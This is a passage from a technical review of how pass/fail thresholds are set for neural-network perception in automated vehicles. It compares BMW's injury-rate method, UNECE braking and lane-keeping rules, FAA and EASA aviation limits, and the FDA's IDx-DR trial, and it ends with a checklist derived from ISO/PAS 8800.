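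Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues name retraining as another change that puts old evidence in doubt, but leave software updates to future work. The assumption that the new situation is no worse than the old one will be harder to defend for a retrained network, because an assessor has no outside source for comparing two versions of a network, like the weather records available for comparing winter and summer.

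Combining a retrained network's test results with the old network's is unsafe because it can hide a decline in performance. If the old network missed 2% of 10,000 pedestrians and the retrained one misses 6% of its first 1,000, the combined miss rate is only 2.4%, even though the rate has tripled. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method never gives old evidence less weight.

How much to retest can depend on the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends first analysing the impact of each safety-relevant change, then running targeted tests for minor changes and possibly re-evaluating the whole system for changes to core behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800 has a subsection on "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", according to ISO's table of contents. There is a strong case for running the full set of recordings every time a perception network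 is retrained, because this takes few resources and nobody can tell in advance which conditions the retraining has affected.

Frequent retesting makes it more likely that a network will pass by luck. A network exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of doing so. If a team trains ten such versions and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Reusing the same recordings is also risky, because developers learn which images cause failures and may adjust the training to them. A criterion for a network that will be retrained should therefore state how many versions the team may test at a given confidence level and when new recordings must replace the old ones.

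## Where do academic research and industrial practice differ?

Researchers usually judge a detector by its score on a public dataset, but BMW's engineers estimated how many people the whole car would injure and compared that figure with the one for human drivers. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes in detail how the company used this method to approve a car with learned components. The car's Personal Pilot L3, BMW's first level 3 system, drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away.

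### From an injury limit to a car on the road

Engineers first describe the product and limit the injuries it may cause. The paper's example is a system for traffic jams on German motorways that hands back to the driver in rain, before roadworks and when the jam clears. For each level of severity, the requirement is:

k · (injury rate with the system) < injury rate of human drivers

The factor k is a safety margin greater than 1. In the example, manual driving leads to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 1.5 combined per 10 million hours. If k were 2, the system would have to stay below 0.75 per 10 million hours. Werling and colleagues exclude crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so a fair comparison must exclude them from the human figure too. The limit is also stricter where people drive more safely, so restricting a system to easy roads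 lowers its risk but may also lower the number of injuries it is allowed to cause.

The engineers then list hazard scenarios, which are traffic situations where the car could cause harm by behaving wrongly. They assess each scenario together with the dangerous behaviour and decide how to handle the risk. They can accept a risk if it is small. In one example, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about 6 times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacts and 10% of the collisions injure someone severely, that adds only 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, or 0.4% of the rate for human drivers. The engineers can also remove a function, such as automatic lane changes, if the planned sensors could not make it safe. For the remaining scenarios, they write safety requirements and design the car to meet them.

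One such requirement covers the partly blocked lane, where three sensor channels vote on emergency braking. For each channel, the engineers measure the distance at which it locates the stationary vehicle accurately enough, but they deliberately set no pass mark for this distance. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres away, it hits the vehicle at about 30 km/h, which is far less dangerous than hitting it at 60 km/h without braking. A rule that accepted only a full stop would count both collisions as the same failure and overstate the risk.

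Next, the engineers find out which conditions affect the detection distance. An example with artificial data shows how testing one condition at a time can mislead them. In the first plan, a team starts from low speed, no rain and a vehicle standing straight in its lane, and changes one of these conditions in each of 100 test runs. Turning the vehicle by 30 degrees appears to make no difference. In the second plan, the team tests all 16 combinations of four conditions six times each. These 96 runs show that the sensor detects a turned vehicle later, but only at high speed. The first plan missed this effect because it included the turned vehicle only at low speed.

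The results go into a simulation that draws the car's speed, the obstacle's position and the sensor errors at random, while preserving the connections between them. Rain, for instance, both shortens the detection distance and makes the road slippery, so drawing the two separately could underestimate the risk. In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters with the blocked lane give an estimate of 5.6 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 11 per 10 million hours, so the design fails because this is more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios together.

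A sensitivity analysis traces the risk mainly to the car's speed. The engineers decide against filtering sensor readings less, because this would speed up the reaction but cause more false braking. They also reject a lower top speed, because it would make the system available too rarely. In the fleet data, they find that vehicles block the lane because traffic in the next lane is congested. They therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the neighbouring lane, and choose the limit so that the total risk becomes acceptable. This makes the detection networks, which were not good enough for the first design, good enough without any changes to them.

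BMW continues to monitor its Personal Pilot L3 after release. When a driver does not take over on request, the car stops by itself. A team works around the clock to analyse every such stop in customers' cars, and BMW switches the system off on stretches of road where unexpected stops cluster. Werling and colleagues report that the system is performing as expected, but they publish no accident or intervention figures.

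### A pass mark for the car, none for the network

BMW can release the system once the estimated risk, added up over all hazard scenarios, meets the injury limit. Engineers reserve a share of the limit for each scenario at the start, but they can reallocate these shares as results come in. A component's measured errors are inputs to the sum. For example, the engineers define what counts as a failure to locate the lane and observe no failure in 2,000 hours of driving. They enter a cautious rate of one failure per 2,000 hours into the calculation, and whether that rate is good enough depends on the rest of the car.

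The final comparison has no stated confidence level. The 95% interval around the simulated risk, about ±19% in the example, accounts only for the limited number of simulated encounters, not for the possibility that the engineers overlooked a scenario or a shared cause of failure. The sum also leaves out software and hardware faults, which BMW controls mainly through the methods in ISO 26262.

Nearly all of these numbers are illustrative. Werling and colleagues warn that they made the examples, especially the numerical values, somewhat less realistic to keep them clear. They disclose neither BMW's value for k nor any production sensor's measured miss rate, so a reader can follow the method but cannot tell how strict the real limit was.

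CARIAD disagrees with Werling and colleagues about what an ASIL should mean for a network. CARIAD's scheme ties the ASIL to the effectiveness of the test methods, while Werling and colleagues would like a revised standard to link each ASIL to a range of failure rates. IEC 61508 combines the two ideas by recommending different methods at each integrity level and giving each level a range of failure rates, from 1 to 10 failures per million hours at the lowest level to 1 to 10 per billion hours at the highest.

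A Volkswagen developer quoted by CARIAD says his team bases its release criteria on performance indicators for individual scenarios, and that this also reduces the need for later tests in the vehicle. CARIAD publishes neither the indicators nor their limits. BMW and Volkswagen both describe release criteria that depend on the scenario, but outsiders cannot check either company's values.

### How good is the evidence for a gap?

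Engineers and researchers often say that academic work on perception is far from what carmakers need. Some of the supposed differences are better documented than others:

| | Typical research | Typical vehicle development | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A high average score | Acceptable risk in one ODD | Expert judgement and a few interviews |
| Data | Public recordings | Private fleets and test tracks | A literature review and a company's own account |
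| Object of the test | One model | A system with redundant sensors | Workshops and a company's own account |
| Main demand on the work | A new result | Evidence that an auditor can trace | Measurements of research code, interviews about industry |
| Thresholds | Public, but seldom derived from accident rates | Mostly unpublished | Visible in the publications, though the motives are unknown |

No study measured the same property in matched academic and industrial projects, so the evidence shows the weaknesses on each side more clearly than the size of the gap between them.

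### Average scores or risk on particular roads

Radlak and colleagues argue that most academic work concentrates on performance figures and neglects how a system can fail. They cite the public leaderboard for the KITTI dataset, which ranks detectors by average precision, but do not count papers to support their claim about "most" work.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, says that much of the research community evaluates models, usually measuring only accuracy. It describes methods for evaluating a complete system where people use it as "largely a green field". These are expert judgements that cite earlier studies, and the report presents no new measurements.

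*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) analyses 217 papers published between January 2015 and September 2020, found by searching seven databases. The review excluded papers that improved performance without offering any safety guarantee, so it can be used to see what safety researchers study, but not to estimate how much of machine-learning research ignores safety.

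Interviews give the best view of industrial practice. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025. The abstract mentions 13 companies, but the list of interviewees names only 11, including Volvo, Scania, Polestar and the supplier Aptiv.

Two interviewees describe different ways to judge performance. A solution architect at Volvo says that engineers calculate accuracy for all scenarios and then "take the worst scenario". A machine-learning engineer from the robotaxi developer Cruise says that a new version may get worse at something if a more important improvement justifies it. Suppose that retraining raises a detector's recall from 97% to 99% by day but lowers it from 90% to 89% at night. The new version is worse under the Volvo architect's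 rule, but the Cruise engineer could accept it if the daytime gain matters more.

Neither rule uses a simple average, which fits the idea that industry looks more closely at particular conditions. But these are remarks by two people, and they do not show how either company makes its final release decision.

The National Academies describe another way to set a target. Designers estimate how accuracy grows with the amount of training data, then weigh the cost of more data against the component's errors and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the system. This is a sensible way to plan a project, but it is incomplete as a safety criterion because the cheapest design may still injure too many people. BMW's method avoids this problem by setting the injury limit first and leaving engineers to find an affordable design that meets it.

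### Public recordings or private fleets

A carmaker's fleet provides information that public datasets lack. BMW's method uses customers' cars to learn how often a scenario occurs, a smaller fleet with the newest sensors to measure detection performance, and a test track for situations rare on the road. In one example, engineers stage a blocked lane 1,000 times, with speeds and positions drawn from the fleet data.

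Researchers with only public data can count the cars a detector missed, but they have almost no basis for estimating how often a car meets a dangerous situation such as a blocked lane. The 150 nuScenes scenes that Patel and Jung used contain about 50 minutes of driving. If a car meets a blocked lane once every 50 hours, there is less than a 2% chance that the recordings include one.

A systematic review by Tambon and colleagues, which covers papers only up to 2020, found little diversity in the datasets and types of model that safety researchers use. The National Academies say that few public datasets exist for safety-critical applications. They propose a new kind of benchmark, with data divided into scenarios and an estimate of how severe the harm could be in each. To pass, a model would have to keep the risk below a limit for every plausible mix of scenarios.

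The hypothetical pedestrian detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 15% in rain. If rain could account for 5% to 25% of encounters, its average miss rate would be between about 2.7% and 5.3%. If the harm from each miss were equally severe and the limit were 5%, the detector would fail, because it has to meet the limit even for the mix of weather with the most rain. Such a benchmark would bring academic tests much closer to a safety criterion, but somebody would still have to supply the severity estimates and the range of mixes, and carmakers hold much of the relevant data.

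Private data have limits too. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with the Swedish automotive industry, part of a project that included Volvo's car and truck makers. Participants asked how far training data from a car's camera would suit a truck, whose camera sits much higher. Similarly, Werling and colleagues argue that engineers can use recordings from cars already on the road to help model traffic, but not to predict how well a new generation of sensors will detect obstacles. A company with millions of recorded kilometres may therefore need new tests for its next vehicle. Outsiders cannot check whether it ran enough of them, because the recordings are private.

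### One model or a whole system

Academic leaderboards rank individual models, while BMW's pass decision applies to the combination of three sensor channels, a voting rule, brakes and a car that limits its own speed. Radlak and colleagues argue that a university group rarely has the resources to follow a component from the first hazard analysis to the finished software in a car. They cite a study that found 1,470 hazards for computer vision alone. Tambon and colleagues found that robustness, uncertainty, explanation and verification are mostly separate fields within research.

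Industry practitioners do not always think in terms of systems. Borg and colleagues write that they repeatedly had to remind participants in the Swedish workshops to consider neural networks as parts of a larger system. The participants agreed that an animal detector should not miss animals or detect nonexistent ones in rain, dusk or glare, but "robustness" remained vague in the discussions and usually meant "something you can trust". Borg and colleagues concluded that research was needed on how to specify and verify an acceptable level of robustness. In 2018, these practitioners had no ready threshold that academics had overlooked.

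Borg and colleagues also reviewed earlier proposals for a "safety cage" and recommended the approach to the industry. A safety cage is an independent, fairly simple mechanism that monitors a complex driving function and intervenes before the car enters a dangerous state. BMW's channels, which request emergency braking when the normal driving function reacts too weakly, follow much the same principle. Published research had described this kind of solution years before the Personal Pilot L3, but the resemblance does not prove influence, since Werling and colleagues do not attribute their design to the Swedish work.

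Academia and industry disagree about how well the network itself must perform. The National Academies find that current ML components fall short of safety-critical standards because training favours common situations over rare ones. They want developers to redesign components so that each maintains a verified accuracy throughout its operational design domain (ODD). Werling and colleagues accept that every sensor channel will sometimes fail, and use redundancy, a narrower ODD and slower driving to keep the total risk acceptable.

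Engineers can use BMW's approach with today's networks. Its weakness is that it assumes they have found the conditions in which several channels fail together. A network that stayed accurate in every condition would reduce this problem, but the National Academies present such networks as a research goal, and engineers cannot yet buy or copy one.

### New results or traceable evidence

Code is one area that has been measured. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026) examined software for the detectors on the KITTI and nuScenes leaderboards. Of the 719 entries, 421 had no link to any code. The study ran automatic checks on the 178 repositories left after duplicates, variants and unusable links were removed.

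A collection of code counted as ready for production if it had no critical errors, such as faults that crash the program, and no high-severity security problems. Only 13 of the 178 collections (7.3%) qualified. In 39% of the collections, some code catches an error and carries on without reporting it. In a car, such code could hide a corrupted camera image from the rest of the system. A collection's popularity, measured by how many users had marked it as a favourite, was unrelated to its number of errors.

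The figure of 7.3% probably overstates how far the code is from working. Camara and colleagues acknowledge that the error checker, Pylint, raises false alarms. For instance, it can report a critical error because a library is missing from the computer running the check. The reported totals are also inconsistent. An average of 55.7 errors across 178 collections implies about 9,900 errors, but the paper elsewhere gives a total of 1,612. None of the checks measures how many pedestrians a detector misses, so code that passes them can still run a dangerous network.

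The study also lacks an industrial comparison. Camara and colleagues cite earlier work by Tabani and colleagues, who compared the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu with the programming guidelines in ISO 26262 and also found significant gaps. The two studies used different measures, so they do not prove that companies write cleaner code than research groups, though that may well be true.

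Interviews suggest that companies have their own difficulty in keeping evidence traceable. Saeeda and Abraham use the term "requirements debt" for requirements that have become outdated, incomplete or inconsistent. They describe several ways in which this happens in perception systems:

- Developers retrain a network or add a capability, but nobody updates the accuracy threshold in the requirements.
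- Software updates arrive faster than the safety team can test them, so unfinished tests pile up.
- A new sensor has a different range or resolution, and the change does not reach every requirement and test that depends on it.
- Countries adjust their vehicle tests separately, so one company has to maintain several versions of the same requirement.

Suppose a specification requires 95% recall for pedestrians up to 50 metres away. If a later version of the car drives faster and must detect them at 80 metres, its detector can pass every documented test and still be unsuitable. An auditor who did not check whether the requirement still matched the car would think the records were complete.

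Saeeda and Abraham analysed more than 800 passages from the interviews, and two researchers coded them independently. The study is good evidence that practitioners encounter these problems, but it does not measure how many requirements are out of date or whether outdated ones have caused accidents. The researchers also chose participants for their expertise, not at random, so the results do not show how common these problems are across the industry.

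The BMW framework by Werling and colleagues and the National Academies agree that test data should be kept out of developers' reach. The framework recommends restricting the development team's access to the validation data, while the National Academies want a separate team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data. A public leaderboard offers weaker protection because hundreds of groups tune their models to the same dataset over many years.

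### Unpublished thresholds

Companies describe their methods much more readily than their limits. BMW withholds k and its sensors' miss rates, CARIAD withholds its performance indicators, and the published quotations from Saeeda and Abraham's interviews contain no accuracy threshold. These three sources are a small basis for a claim about the whole industry.

None of these sources establishes why companies keep the values private. Competition is one plausible reason, and liability is another, since people would question a published miss rate after a crash. There is also a good technical reason to withhold the values, because a sensor's miss rate means little without the voting rule, the ODD and the speed of the car. A single published number could mislead readers or encourage suppliers to copy it into an unsuitable design.

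That argument does not apply to the factor k, which compares injuries with the system to injuries without it and can be understood without any knowledge of the sensors. If a company published k, outsiders could judge how much safer than a human driver it requires its car to be. Researchers without access to companies' real limits use round numbers, such as the 1% and 0.1% that Patel and Jung chose for wrong detections. Their statistical methods remain valid for other values, but nobody outside the companies can say whether the round numbers are ten times too lenient or ten times too strict.

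Secrecy occurs in academic research as well as in industry. On the leaderboard, 421 entries (59%) have no link to code, so other researchers cannot easily reproduce their results. Camara and colleagues did not record how many of these entries came from companies.

### Collaboration and the criteria it has produced

Academic research and industrial practice overlap. Werling has a co-author at the Technical University of Munich, and Borg's co-authors include engineers from Volvo's truck business. Radlak is affiliated with both a safety consultancy and a university, and the aerospace companies Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier were partners in the project behind Tambon's review. Academics also help write standards. According to Radlak and colleagues, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the team that proposed the initial draft of UL 4600.

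Joint work of this kind spreads methods but has rarely produced numerical criteria. Neither UL 4600 nor the guidance by Radlak and colleagues sets any. Radlak and colleagues also describe *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper by 11 companies that divides the development of ML components into four steps but does not define exactly which documents developers must produce. The Swedish project identified problems and recommended safety cages but did not set an acceptable level of robustness.

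Anyone can immediately apply Camara and colleagues' rule for code by running the same free tools and rejecting software with critical errors or severe security problems. The rule is a useful first filter if somebody reviews the false alarms, but it does not test whether the network recognises a pedestrian.

BMW's inequality comes closest to a usable safety criterion. It specifies what to measure, which direction is safer and a comparison with human drivers, and it applies to any system whose injury rate engineers can estimate. To use it, another company would have to choose its own k and confidence level, find accident statistics for the same kind of road, and collect enough fleet and sensor data to run the simulation. Salay and colleagues' safety-case template is an academic counterpart that works down from a crash limit to the errors in single frames. Both yield a limit only for the car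 and conditions in the calculation, so a supplier cannot apply a miss rate from either to a different vehicle.

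## Do regulators and other industries set numerical thresholds?

Regulators set numerical thresholds, but nearly always for the whole product. A UN rule limits the speed at which a car may hit an obstacle in a test, and aviation guidance limits how often an aircraft system may fail. Neither limits how many pedestrians or signs a neural network may miss. Medicine comes closest to having a threshold for the machine-learning component, because a diagnostic product consists of little besides the model.

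### Fixed tests for braking and lane keeping

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply, including some outside Europe. Under type approval, an authority checks a new vehicle model against these rules before the manufacturer may sell it.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152*, in force since January 2020, covers emergency braking in cars and vans. In one test, a passenger car drives at 60 km/h towards a stationary car on a dry road, and the driver does nothing. The car may hit the obstacle at no more than 35 km/h, after losing about two thirds of its kinetic energy. It must stop without contact if it approaches at 40 km/h. The original rule allowed faster impacts with pedestrians, but a later amendment applies the same maximum impact speeds to pedestrians as to cars, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs (*UN R152*).

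These limits are public and identical for every manufacturer, but they apply only to the outcome. A car can pass without any neural network, or with one that stops detecting the obstacle for several frames, as long as the car still brakes in time.

Testers also drive each scenario only twice, and may repeat it once if one run fails. A car that fails one run in ten passes a given scenario 97% of the time. The regulation caps failed runs at 10% within a group of tests, which rules out some of these cars. But a car that fails once in 100 runs and one that fails once in 10,000 will both pass almost every time.

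UNECE's Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function for motorways. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised its top speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). One of its rules concerns a slower vehicle that cuts into the car's lane. If the other driver holds a steady speed and the sideways movement was visible for long enough, the car must avoid a collision whenever:

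TTC > Δv / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

TTC is the time to collision when the other vehicle enters the lane, and Δv is the difference in speed. The right-hand side is the time a car needs to avoid a collision if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. For a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), that is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. If the other vehicle cuts in closer than that, a collision doesn't break this rule.

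The formula separates avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, which is useful for any pass/fail criterion. It sets no failure rate, so in principle the car is not allowed to cause any avoidable collisions. There is little evidence to show that a car meets this standard. An interpretation of the regulation, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, lists some compulsory physical tests and requires at least one physical test for each of certain other provisions, where possible. By the rule of three, even 30 successful cut-in tests would show only that the car fails in fewer than about 10% of cut-ins.

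### The 2026 rules for automated driving systems

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval and a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN Regulation is numbered 185 in the amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

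Under the technical regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises it, a manufacturer must:

- run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life;
- test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads;
- write a safety case showing that the system can safely do all of the driving;
- monitor the vehicles after sale and report on their safety.

Authorities can audit the safety management system, and the rules include a framework for judging whether the tests are credible. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver in BMW's injury comparison, because accident statistics include drunk, tired and distracted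 drivers. It is also harder to quantify, since nobody collects separate accident statistics for careful drivers.

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the UNECE rules do not prescribe a "single, bright-line performance metric". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted them told the forum in March 2026 that they rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring. UNECE has thus moved away from fixed tests as cars take over more of the driving. This is understandable, because a short list of scenarios can represent emergency braking much better than a whole city. But it leaves the assessor in the same position as under UL 4600.

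In early December 2026, the new UN Regulation was not yet in force, because the treaty behind it gives countries six months to object. Countries that voted for the Global Technical Regulation have to start the process of adopting it into national law, which can take much longer.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't set a numerical threshold either. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, which is close to a definition of a pass/fail criterion. This requirement doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new type-approval rules on AI safety components.

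### Aviation: numbers for failures, levels for software

Aviation regulators have published probability limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced them in 1982, when aircraft systems were becoming too complex to judge by simpler rules. The current limits for large aircraft are in FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*. In the table below, the last column applies the rule of three to show how much flying without a failure would support each limit at 95% confidence:

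| Severity | Possible effect | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free flight hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

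No manufacturer can fly 3 billion hours before certification, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts. The FAA treats the limits as guidelines, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

Under a second rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, so calculating a low probability is not enough. The FAA treats multiple failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. By that definition, if spray from a truck blinded a car's camera and laser scanner together, it would count as one failure.

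The FAA accepts that nobody can exhaustively test a complex system, so software developers follow prescribed processes instead of meeting error rates derived from the probability limits. These processes become stricter with the severity of a possible failure. For aircraft, they range from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous) and C (major) to lower levels. This approach resembles the use of ASILs in ISO 26262 and has the same weakness for neural networks.

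The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants the two approaches to meet. Its guidance of March 2024 suggests a way to connect a network's test results with the aircraft's safety assessment:

1. Describe the ways the component can fail, choose metrics and propose early thresholds.
2. Convert the metrics into a cautious estimate of the probability of each failure.
3. Add a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between the network's error on the data used to develop it and its error in operation.
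4. Calculate how later processing changes the probability, for example by combining several images.
5. Find the parts of the ODD where errors cluster, and restrict the system's use there or add protection.

If a network misses 2% of signs in its development data and the calculated gap is at most 1 percentage point, the safety assessment should assume a miss rate of 3%. If the system cannot tolerate 3%, the applicant can reduce the gap by restricting how the network learns, or change the system around the network. EASA warns that these error rates are averages and says that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is still challenging. Pai's calculation for "No Entry" signs gives an example of the result, converting the limit for a minor failure into a recall of 0.9.

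The applicant supplies every number in this procedure. EASA instead limits where a network may be used. At first, it will not accept learned components at levels A or B, so their failure must not be hazardous or catastrophic. This excludes the two rows of the table that would need 30 million flight hours or more. A regulator can therefore keep networks out of the functions where evidence would be hardest to obtain, even if it cannot specify how good a network must be.

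The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for learned components, ARP6983/ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the FAA, describes a draft limited to networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. The draft goes only up to level C for aircraft, but for air traffic systems it goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 guidance. The slides call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The thresholds are to come from the system's requirements, so each applicant would still have to derive them.

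None of this work was complete in late 2026. The first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, in response to the AI Act, and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). EASA told a trade magazine that the specifications would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). A second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation rules.

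### An eye-disease detector with thresholds fixed in advance

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It was the first AI system that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. None had a history of the disease. The trial fixed its thresholds beforehand:

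| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease whom the system detects | More than 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity: share of patients without it whom the system clears | More than 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Sensitivity is the medical name for recall. Two thresholds are necessary because a system that referred every patient to a specialist would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The trial also measured how often the system could use a patient's images, which was 96.1% of the time. Without that third measure, a system could improve its scores by rejecting difficult patients, much as a car's detector can meet a limit on wrong detections by reporting almost nothing.

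The sensitivity result is less certain than the specificity result. Only 198 participants had the disease, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. The system detected about 173 of the 198, and would have needed to detect 179 to raise the lower limit of the interval above 85%.

Several features of the problem made thresholds possible. The trial defined the disease as damage at level 35 or higher on an established scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye. A specialised reading centre made the reference diagnosis from wider photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, which were better evidence than the system received. The participants came from the kind of clinic where doctors would use the product, and the system's operators had standard training. Each patient also counted as one independent unit, unlike the frames of a video.

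The tolerable error rate was also high enough to test. A system with a sensitivity of 87% misses about one patient in eight. That may be acceptable in screening, where the disease usually develops slowly and a later examination can still find it, but a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian has no comparable later chance to prevent a collision.

The 85% threshold was specific to this trial, not a general FDA limit. When the FDA authorised the software, it created a device class for software of this kind, according to its *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*. The rule for that class requires clinical evidence of sensitivity and specificity but sets no minimum for either.

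Later trials followed a similar pattern. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of a successor with a cheaper handheld camera. The FDA advised on the endpoints and statistical tests, and the researchers registered both publicly, although the registration is dated 26 days after enrolment began. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of a competing product with more than 1,200 patients, which again compared the product's results with those of a reading centre.

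Software updates need less evidence. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes how the manufacturer tested a later version on 850 participants from the original trial instead of recruiting new ones. This takes less work but carries the same risk as reusing a car detector's test recordings. In December 2024, the FDA finalised guidance that lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes, including the tests and acceptance criteria for each. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Carmakers that retrain their networks could use the same approach, setting the criterion before they train the new version.

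### A general standard for AI in safety functions

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have also looked for an approach that suits every industry. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assure Class I with existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that only supports development or has no influence on safety.

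The classes help a developer decide how much extra evidence to collect, but they include no error rates, and a technical report contains no requirements. Another series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, guidance and worked examples.

### What driving lacks

The eye-disease trial and the braking test have several features that a pedestrian detector on public roads does not:

| | Eye-disease detector | Emergency braking test | Pedestrian detector on the road |
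|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Diagnosis by a reading centre | Measured impact speed | Labels that depend on who counts as visible |
| Conditions | A defined patient group and a set camera | A short list of scenarios | Weather, roads and people that vary by region |
| Independent unit | A patient | A test run | Often a whole drive |
| Effect of an error | A missed or unnecessary referral | A known impact | Anything from nothing to a death |
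| Surrounding system | The same in every clinic | The complete car | Different in every model |

Closing the first three gaps would mostly take effort. An industry could agree on labelling rules, count drives instead of frames and measure how often pedestrians cross in the rain. Results would then be comparable, and a regulator could at least require companies to report them in the same form.

The last two gaps are harder to close. A clinic refers the patient to a specialist whichever disease detector it uses, but one car may compensate for a missed detection with a second sensor or a lower speed, while another may not compensate at all. Aviation has the same difficulty. Its regulators have used probability limits for decades but have not set a common miss rate for neural networks.

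A road regulator could avoid this problem by prescribing the remaining conditions, as Regulation 152 does with its dry road, fixed targets and test speeds. Such a rule might limit the miss rate for pedestrians within 40 metres of a car that drives at 50 km/h and relies on one camera. Any manufacturer whose car has a second sensor would have good reason to ask for a different limit.

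## How can a proposed criterion be checked against the standards?

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 set no detection rate, but an engineer can turn their requirements into six questions to ask of any proposed criterion:

1. **Does it trace to the acceptance criterion?** A reader should be able to recalculate the threshold from the vehicle's limit on harm. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements from functional requirements, safety requirements handed down from the vehicle, the input space, AI safety properties, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. Copying a number from another project is not on that list.
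2. **Does it predict hazardous behaviour?** *EPSM* gives an example in which a car approaches an intersection and its detector misses the one vehicle on a collision course. The F1 score still lies between 0.76 and 0.93, while *EPSM*'s own safety score for objects falls from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames.
3. **Does it hold in every triggering condition?** Under ISO/PAS 8800, test cases have to verify the requirements within the specified input space, and developers must report any part of it where the component falls short.
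4. **Does it state a confidence level based on independent units?** Successive frames of one drive do not count separately.
5. **Can a useless detector pass?** Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, call a detector safe if its boxes cover every object and never lie farther away than the object. They point out that a detector could satisfy this rule by placing every box directly in front of the car, which could then never move. They therefore keep ordinary accuracy scores alongside the rule.
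6. **Can an outsider repeat the test?** The outsider may be an assessor bound to secrecy, but needs the data, the labelling rules, the cut-off and the software version.

The questions about tracing, hazardous behaviour and triggering conditions follow closely from the standards. The other three are an interpretation of the developer's duty to justify each requirement and provide evidence that the component meets it. A criterion that fails one check may still be useful, but the safety case then needs other evidence on that point.

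### The stop-sign detector

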